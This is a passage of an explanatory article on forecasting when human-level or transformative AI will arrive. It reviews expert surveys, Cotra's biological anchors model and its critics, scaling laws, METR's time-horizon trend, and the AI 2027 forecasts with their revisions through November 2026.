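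Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. In one part of the 2023 survey, they estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input, such as funding or researcher effort. Grace and colleagues suspected a misunderstanding because they received many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected. They also write that researchers' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" and offer them as one piece of evidence among several.

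The survey is much better as a record of opinion than as a forecast. It shows that AI researchers have no common view of when HLMI will arrive, so claims that experts agree on an early or a late date are wrong. Many of the researchers may not realize how divided they are. When asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

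The survey also shows that expecting human-level AI within a few decades was an ordinary opinion in the field before the advances of 2025 and 2026. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a smaller survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, had reported a similar median of 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Its milestone was easier than the one for which the later survey gave a median of 2047, because it required machines only to match a typical person in most professions. If both groups applied the definitions they were given, researchers had become considerably more optimistic by 2023. But respondents treat definitions loosely, so they may equally have been giving the same vague answer, "around the middle of the century", to two different questions.

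Some answers were stable across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Each time, the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of HLMI was also 20% each time. This consistency does not show that the answers are accurate, but they at least reflect a lasting opinion rather than a reaction to the latest product.

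Respondents are probably most reliable about what they have seen for themselves. The survey asked whether their own area of AI had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first, and the 2016 and 2022 rounds gave similar majorities. Memory may exaggerate recent events, and the median respondent had spent only five years in the area. But respondents were describing work they followed every day, and they could soon see whether a method had succeeded. Their answers therefore come much closer than a forecast about 2047 to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert.

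## Forecasting from training compute: the biological anchors model

Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrived at a date. The most influential attempt to calculate one is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) became a standard reference, even though Cotra had asked readers not to share its main charts widely because the draft might contain errors and did not express the organization's official view.

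The biological anchors model estimates when an AI project could afford the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI model. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, many copies of such an AI model would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra considered this an easier milestone than HLMI, because AI could have that effect while people still did some of the work.

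### The anchors

Like Moravec in the 1990s, Cotra started with the brain's computing speed, which she put at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times his figure. Moravec had looked for a computer that could run a human-like mind, but training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra therefore needed the brain's equivalent of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. There are several ways to count it, and she called each one an anchor.

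The lifetime anchor is the number of operations one brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ over a billion seconds. Cotra set the median ten thousand times higher, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure would have implied that the AI systems of 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, which they were not. The evolution anchor is the total computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

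The other anchors take only the brain's speed from biology and work out the rest from machine learning:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{operations per second of experience} \times \text{seconds per example} \times \text{number of examples}$$

A "second of experience" is the amount of data a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text. The number of examples depends on how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has. Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. This may be a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for running a company.

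| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ | 20% |
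| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | the requirement is higher than the anchors suggest | not stated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgments, and she named the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. For comparison, Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

### From a cost to a date

The rest of the model forecasts what training run the richest project could afford, using three trends. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. Spending on the most expensive training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 to 2.5 years until it approaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.

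If $S(t)$ is the spending in year $t$, $H(t)$ the number of operations per dollar and $A_i(t)$ the gain from better algorithms since 2020, the chance that training is affordable by year $t$ is

$$P(t) = \sum_i w_i\,F_i\big(S(t)\,H(t)\,A_i(t)\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of anchor $i$ and $F_i(x)$ is the chance, under that anchor, that $x$ operations are enough. The product in the brackets is called effective compute. The resulting curve reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and 78% in 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

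Cotra expected the curve to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays. She expected it to understate the chance in the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another route by then.

How much does an error in the anchors matter? If the requirement is uncertain by a factor $R$ and effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the date is uncertain by $\ln R / \ln g$ years. For a factor of a million and fourfold growth, that is

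$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln 4} \approx 10 \text{ years}.$$

If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, perhaps because companies had run out of money, the same uncertainty would amount to 34 years.

The table below shows when training compute would reach each anchor's median if it grew steadily from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It uses two growth rates from later analysts: 3.6 times a year, which they attributed to forecasts like Cotra's, and 10.7 times a year, which they measured in practice.

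| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The highest median estimate of the training compute required is ten trillion times the lowest, but at the faster growth rate the dates they imply are only 12 years apart. Switching from the slower rate to the faster one makes the medium-horizon date almost ten years earlier. At the slower rate, cutting the compute requirement by a factor of nearly 200,000 would have the same effect.

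The weights can matter just as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, got a median of about 2030 by replacing Cotra's distribution of training requirements with one he found more reasonable and keeping her other inputs.

### The revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Two years of events and further thought had roughly tripled her odds for 2036, which is equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.

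Much of that force came from lowering the target. Cotra originally pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. If people alone would need ten years to get from that point to an AI scientist, AI that made research ten times faster would cut the time to one year. Coding also gives quick feedback and has plenty of training data, which made the short horizons more plausible.

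Other reasons concerned the inputs. Cotra had based the price of computing on an outdated chip, overlooked the discounts that large companies get, and underestimated how efficiently they use their chips. Together these errors made her price estimate nearly ten times too high. Correcting a tenfold error moves the date by less than two years if effective compute grows fourfold a year. She also expected AI's commercial success to attract more research funding, and noted that progress had not stalled.

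Cotra acknowledged the social pressures on her forecast. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

### The same model with superforecasters' inputs

Eighty superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. About 32 of them answered questions that resemble Cotra's inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into the model without changing its anchors or weights.

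| | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Training affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Training affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
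| Median year | 2050 | about 2090 |

The new median was forty years later, mostly because of spending. Over 25 years, Cotra's rates for spending and prices multiply the available computation about a millionfold, while the superforecasters' rates multiply it only about 540-fold. The superforecasters also predicted faster algorithmic progress, but the model caps the total gain from algorithms, so this could not make up the difference.

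The superforecasters underestimated spending. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so the largest run had probably passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024 before the tournament ended. The comparison on algorithms is less exact, because they were asked only about image recognition.

The superforecasters did not believe the model's output either. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance that transformative AI, defined as a year of more than 15% economic growth, would arrive by 2070. In a later survey, their own median estimate was 3.75%. They also put the chance of such growth by 2100 at 3%, which is inconsistent, because the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070.

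### The forecasts against the measurements

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. It relies on John Crox's analysis of a 2023 update to the model, in which Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

| Yearly growth factor | Expected | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
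| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. That was impressive, since GPT-3 had cost only about $5 million to train and few people in 2020 foresaw the data center boom. About three quarters of the shortfall in their forecast growth rate came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

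Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match a fixed score halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to two years or more because researchers cannot directly optimize for a transformative model before one exists. The adjustment was sensible but went in the wrong direction. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2022 that the halving time was nine months, and a threefold yearly gain implies seven and a half months.

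The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that this part of the forecast relied on a single paper. The model used a single number for the rate instead of a range, so its curve did not reflect the uncertainty Cotra expressed in the text. The curve gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

When Crox reran Davidson's version with the measured growth rates, the median was 2030. Astral Codex Ten considers this encouraging because correcting one or two inputs brought the model into line with current opinion, although current opinion is also a forecast. The rerun keeps the brain-based requirements, which only the arrival of AGI can test. Even the measured growth is less precise than it looks, because the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold depending on whether researchers measure it on an easy task or a hard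 one.

The record for the inputs themselves is good. Sarma and colleagues say that trends in computing power and investment have predictive value. They also report that the central estimates for AGI from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s, though these models extend many of the same trends.

### Whether the brain says anything about the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the date of AGI depends on the supply of computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two.

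In his best-known argument, Yudkowsky noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless for dating AGI, and Yudkowsky thought that comparing their computation was useless for the same reason. He also pointed out that Cotra's median forecast put AGI 30 years away, as the writer Charles Platt had said AI forecasts always do.

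Yudkowsky also objected to Cotra's assumption that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years. At that rate, they would have improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, and the later measurements also suggest that Cotra's rate was much too slow.

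Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended a more modest use of the model. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he presents the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. If an extremely wasteful way of training transformative AI becomes affordable in 2050, someone will probably have built it by then, either that way or more cheaply. Cotra had made a similar point in the original report, so a new kind of AI would not necessarily refute the report.

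Yudkowsky replied that the wasteful method might not work at all. He suspected that models built like GPT-3 would not get much better than GPT-3 itself. Later models did get much better, which counts against him, although their developers also added new training methods. Astral Codex Ten notes that he had a second reason to expect AGI before 2050: he thought researchers would find a faster approach if the existing one was slow. AGI well before 2050 now looks more likely, but so far this is because the existing approach has progressed quickly.

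Yudkowsky's claim was too strong, because an upper limit carries some information. It can be evidence against a confident forecast that AGI is a century away. It is much less useful for choosing between 2030 and 2045, and people have drawn very different dates from the same report. Karnofsky's median was about 2060, while several people he knew expected transformative AI within 15 years.

### What scaling laws measure

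Much of the confidence in larger training runs comes from scaling laws. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its error, or loss, is low when it gives high probabilities to the words that actually follow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that this error $L$ falls smoothly as training compute $C$ rises, roughly as

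$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 11%, and a million times as much halves it. These laws can be very accurate. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

Nobody knows which level of error amounts to AGI. A model can reduce its error by learning spelling, facts or how to follow an argument, and the scaling law predicts only the total error. In 2020 a forecaster could have calculated the error of a model with a million times GPT-3's training compute, but the curve would not have shown whether that model could run a business. The curve also leaves out the gains developers have made since 2024 by letting models compute longer before they answer.

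The same finding can support both an earlier and a later date. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that smaller models trained on more data reach a lower error for the same computation, so a good model took less computation to train. But in Cotra's model this was a reason to expect a later date, because she had fixed the network's size by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data.

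Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to turn a model's error into a threshold without comparing the model to the brain. It estimates how much text a judge would need to tell a model's writing from a person's. Suppose the model's error, measured in natural-log units per word, is 0.1 above the lowest possible value. Each word then gives the judge about 0.1 units of evidence. A likelihood ratio of 100 requires ln 100, or 4.6 units, so the judge needs 46 words. If the excess error is 0.001, the judge needs 4,600 words. A model that could pass for a scientist over the length of a whole paper could presumably write a scientific paper.

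According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a median of 2036, but they only extend past trends and are not the considered view of Epoch AI's staff. The model's threshold is also debatable, because an AI could do excellent science without writing like a person, and the ability to imitate text is weak evidence of the ability to do physical work.

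### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) each year, and that better algorithms were adding the equivalent of another half. He wrote that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a smart high-school student with GPT-4 in 2023. By the end of 2027, he expected about five more orders of magnitude from computation and algorithms combined, along with tools and training that would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce models able to do the work of AI researchers.

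Aschenbrenner's growth rate was almost exactly right. His two half orders of magnitude a year multiply to a factor of ten, and the measured figure is 10.7. His threshold is much less secure, because school levels are not a unit of measurement. GPT-4 could pass professional exams that few high-school students would pass, yet it failed at simple tasks that most of them could do. Someone who had compared it with a different kind of person would have drawn a different trend line through the same data.

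His threshold is also lower than most of Cotra's. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so five more orders of magnitude would make about 2 × 10³⁰. That is below her short-horizon median of 10³², even after adding the gains in algorithms between 2020 and GPT-4. But at the measured growth rate, effective compute would reach even her medium-horizon median about four years after 2027. Most of the 23-year gap between his date and her original median therefore came from different assumptions about how fast effective compute would grow, and people can now measure that growth.

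Aschenbrenner expected this growth to slow in the early 2030s, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending and the easiest improvements to chips and algorithms will already have been made. If he is right, AGI is much more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in any given year after it. If AGI required a thousand times the effective compute available when growth slowed, reaching that level would take another three years at the measured rate, but 17 years if effective compute grew by 50% a year.

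## Forecasting from task length: METR's trend and AI 2027

Aschenbrenner's forecast had no proper unit for what AI models can do. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed using the time skilled people need for the tasks a model can complete. METR's chart shows this time rising steeply and fairly steadily with models' release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

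### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks involve software, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into classes. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. To set a task's length, METR times several software engineers, who usually make about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. AI models then try the same tasks repeatedly without help, and the time they take doesn't count.

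Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time $t$, $\alpha$ rises with the model's ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the task length at which $p$ is one half, is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. A model with a one-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

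The horizon does not measure how long an AI can work unattended, though people often read it that way. It also sets a low standard of reliability, since the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, lists METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which assumes exponential growth. The original line fitted very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis. A good fit to past data can't show that growth will stay exponential, because the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential.

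### From seven months to 3.6

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

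Progress did speed up. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so seven-month doublings would have brought it to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR measured. But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which models and tasks go into the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, gave these doubling times:

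| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original scores for the oldest models) |
| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In January 2026, METR's data supported doubling times from 2.9 to 6.4 months. The November estimate of 3.6 months is within that range, so the fall from seven months is partly due to a change in what METR was averaging. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already noticed the faster pace in August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

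The difference between the two columns comes mostly from the tasks. With the revised set, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend line steeper. METR acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

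Long tasks are the hardest to measure. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that were supposed to take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

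The shortage of long tasks made the results for the best models very imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR by then, reported these figures and wrote that she did not take the specific number literally. METR excluded models with horizons above 16 hours from its fitted trend, and the November update added much longer tasks.

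The growth rate is more secure than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed task lengths. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task were really twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rate. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its fastest engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

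### Whether longer tasks will follow the same line

A tenfold increase in the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They see no reason in advance to expect the roughly straight relationship in the rest of the data to continue for tasks of weeks or months. It could have another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one.

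Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that calling AI progress exponential requires a scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. This is a good reason to avoid saying that AI in general is "improving exponentially". The objection is weaker against a forecast of the horizon, which only requires the measured trend to continue, but it applies again when a forecaster has to explain what a horizon of 2,000 hours would mean.

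METR's trend also comes mainly from tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers, but cautions that the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere. In its November update, METR added tasks that require more judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

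An AI researcher's work is much more like designing a useful test than fixing a program with a known fault, so these failures matter for any forecast of automated research. But they don't show how long the gap will last, since models were also failing at most hour-long programming tasks as recently as 2024.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the METR trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the trend implied horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap could come from the comparison itself, because Naam estimated the implied horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. If the gap is real but constant, it delays a forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. Naam also found that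 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer.

### From a task length to a date

Suppose the horizon is $H_0$ today, AI needs a horizon of $H^*$, and the horizon doubles every $d$ months. The wait is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0} \text{ months}.$$

One working month (167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away from the starting point of 27 hours on 20 November 2026. The table also gives dates for longer targets, using both METR's latest doubling time and its original one.

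| Target at 50% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| one year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| ten years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

These dates are not very sensitive to measurement error. If METR has overestimated today's horizon by a factor of 2.3, each date moves later by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. The dates depend more on the success rate required. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and if the same ratio holds for later models, requiring 80% success would add nine months at the faster rate or 17 at the slower one.

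The choice of target is a bigger problem, because no data can settle it. Months and years are convenient units of human work, and nothing special is known to happen when a model can complete tasks that long. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's line to the same one-month and one-year marks, but describes the results as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace products.

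Both short and long targets are reasonable. An engineer's year consists mostly of smaller jobs, so a horizon of a week or two might be enough if people or other AI systems can divide a project into week-long pieces and check each one. But engineers also use things in October that they learned in January, and they notice when a project is no longer worth doing. Separate tasks with fixed instructions don't test these abilities well, however long each task is.

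Even the right task-length target for software engineering would not be a target for AGI, which covers far more than programming. Sarma and colleagues use task length more cautiously, suggesting that policymakers should reconsider the assumptions behind longer timelines when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. At the November rate, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks in about May 2027.

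### AI 2027 and the faster-than-exponential curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most famous forecast to use METR's trend, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027, then speeds up research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median when the forecast has a long tail of later dates.

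The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, turned this reasoning into a computer simulation called the AI Futures Model. In its original form, the model produces a date in three steps:

1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI.
2. The model converts that horizon into effective compute, the measure that Cotra's biological anchors model also used.
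3. It simulates how fast effective compute grows, including the help that AI gives to AI research, and continues the simulation past the Automated Coder to more capable systems.

AI 2027 assumed that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One argument for this is that each doubling requires fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-year projects to two-year projects, for example, probably requires less learning than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. Another argument is that an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

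The assumption has a large effect on the date. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The one-year target then moves from October 2028 to April 2028, and the ten-year target from September 2029 to October 2028. The total time for all future doublings is

$$\frac{3.6}{1 - 0.9} = 36 \text{ months},$$

so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029, and any target, however long, must fall before then. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the curve becomes infinite in November 2032. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether doublings are shrinking by 10%, 5% or not at all, but the measured doubling time in January varied more than twofold with the choice of models and tasks.

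Critics also pointed out that the curve was already too steep for 2025. One commenter on tdo's post noted that AI 2027's faster-than-exponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was about a tenth of that in August, and the commenter doubted that any model would reach four hours by then. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the end of the year. Its 50% horizon was only about five hours, so its 80% horizon was almost certainly well below four.

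The forecasters accepted part of this criticism. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". The forecasters did not know which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and acknowledged that disagreement about the curve's shape could lead to vastly different predictions. They still expected growth to be somewhat faster than exponential. Four months earlier they had called METR's trend flawed but "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

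The shorter doubling times since 2024 fit both their curve and a single jump to a faster exponential. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an early 2026 forum post, favored the second explanation. It attributed the faster trend to companies' rapidly growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. By November 2026 the horizon was still growing tenfold a year. If the slowdown doesn't come in 2027 either, the case for a lasting acceleration will be stronger.

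### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August 2026 the forecasters added two more ways to date the Automated Coder. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially, so that an uplift of 1, meaning no speed-up, counts as zero. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. This gives

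$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

or May 2028.

Uplift has a clearer endpoint than the time horizon, since a company whose engineers work 20 or 30 times faster with AI has automated nearly all of their coding. But the current uplift is much less certain. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated an average of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder in May 2029, and 4 puts it in September 2027.

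Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were surprised that all three methods gave quite similar dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. The agreement is some reassurance, but the methods aren't independent. The same three people estimated how much uplift and revenue an Automated Coder would require, and all three methods feed into the same simulation.

### The revisions

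The group has published its changes of mind and the reasons for them. When the scenario was published, its co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Later forecasts used other milestones, so only table rows with the same milestone are comparable.

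| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
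| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027, according to every author |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Between the start of 2026 and August, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for the Automated Coder about two years earlier. New measurements explain only part of this change. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, cutting the target to a third brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his April revision. That part of the revision came from his judgment of what an Automated Coder needs, which METR's data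 don't measure.

The medians also don't show how uncertain some forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. They had worked on the same model with the same data, yet Lifland's range was more than ten times as wide. Their forecasts differed in the same way as Ruth's and Omar's.

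The November revision relied mainly on a different kind of evidence, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

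When an observation is that unlikely, either the model or the observation could be wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors. Their dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. They got the earliest date by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and the latest by extrapolating from AI company employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

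### How the forecasts have fared

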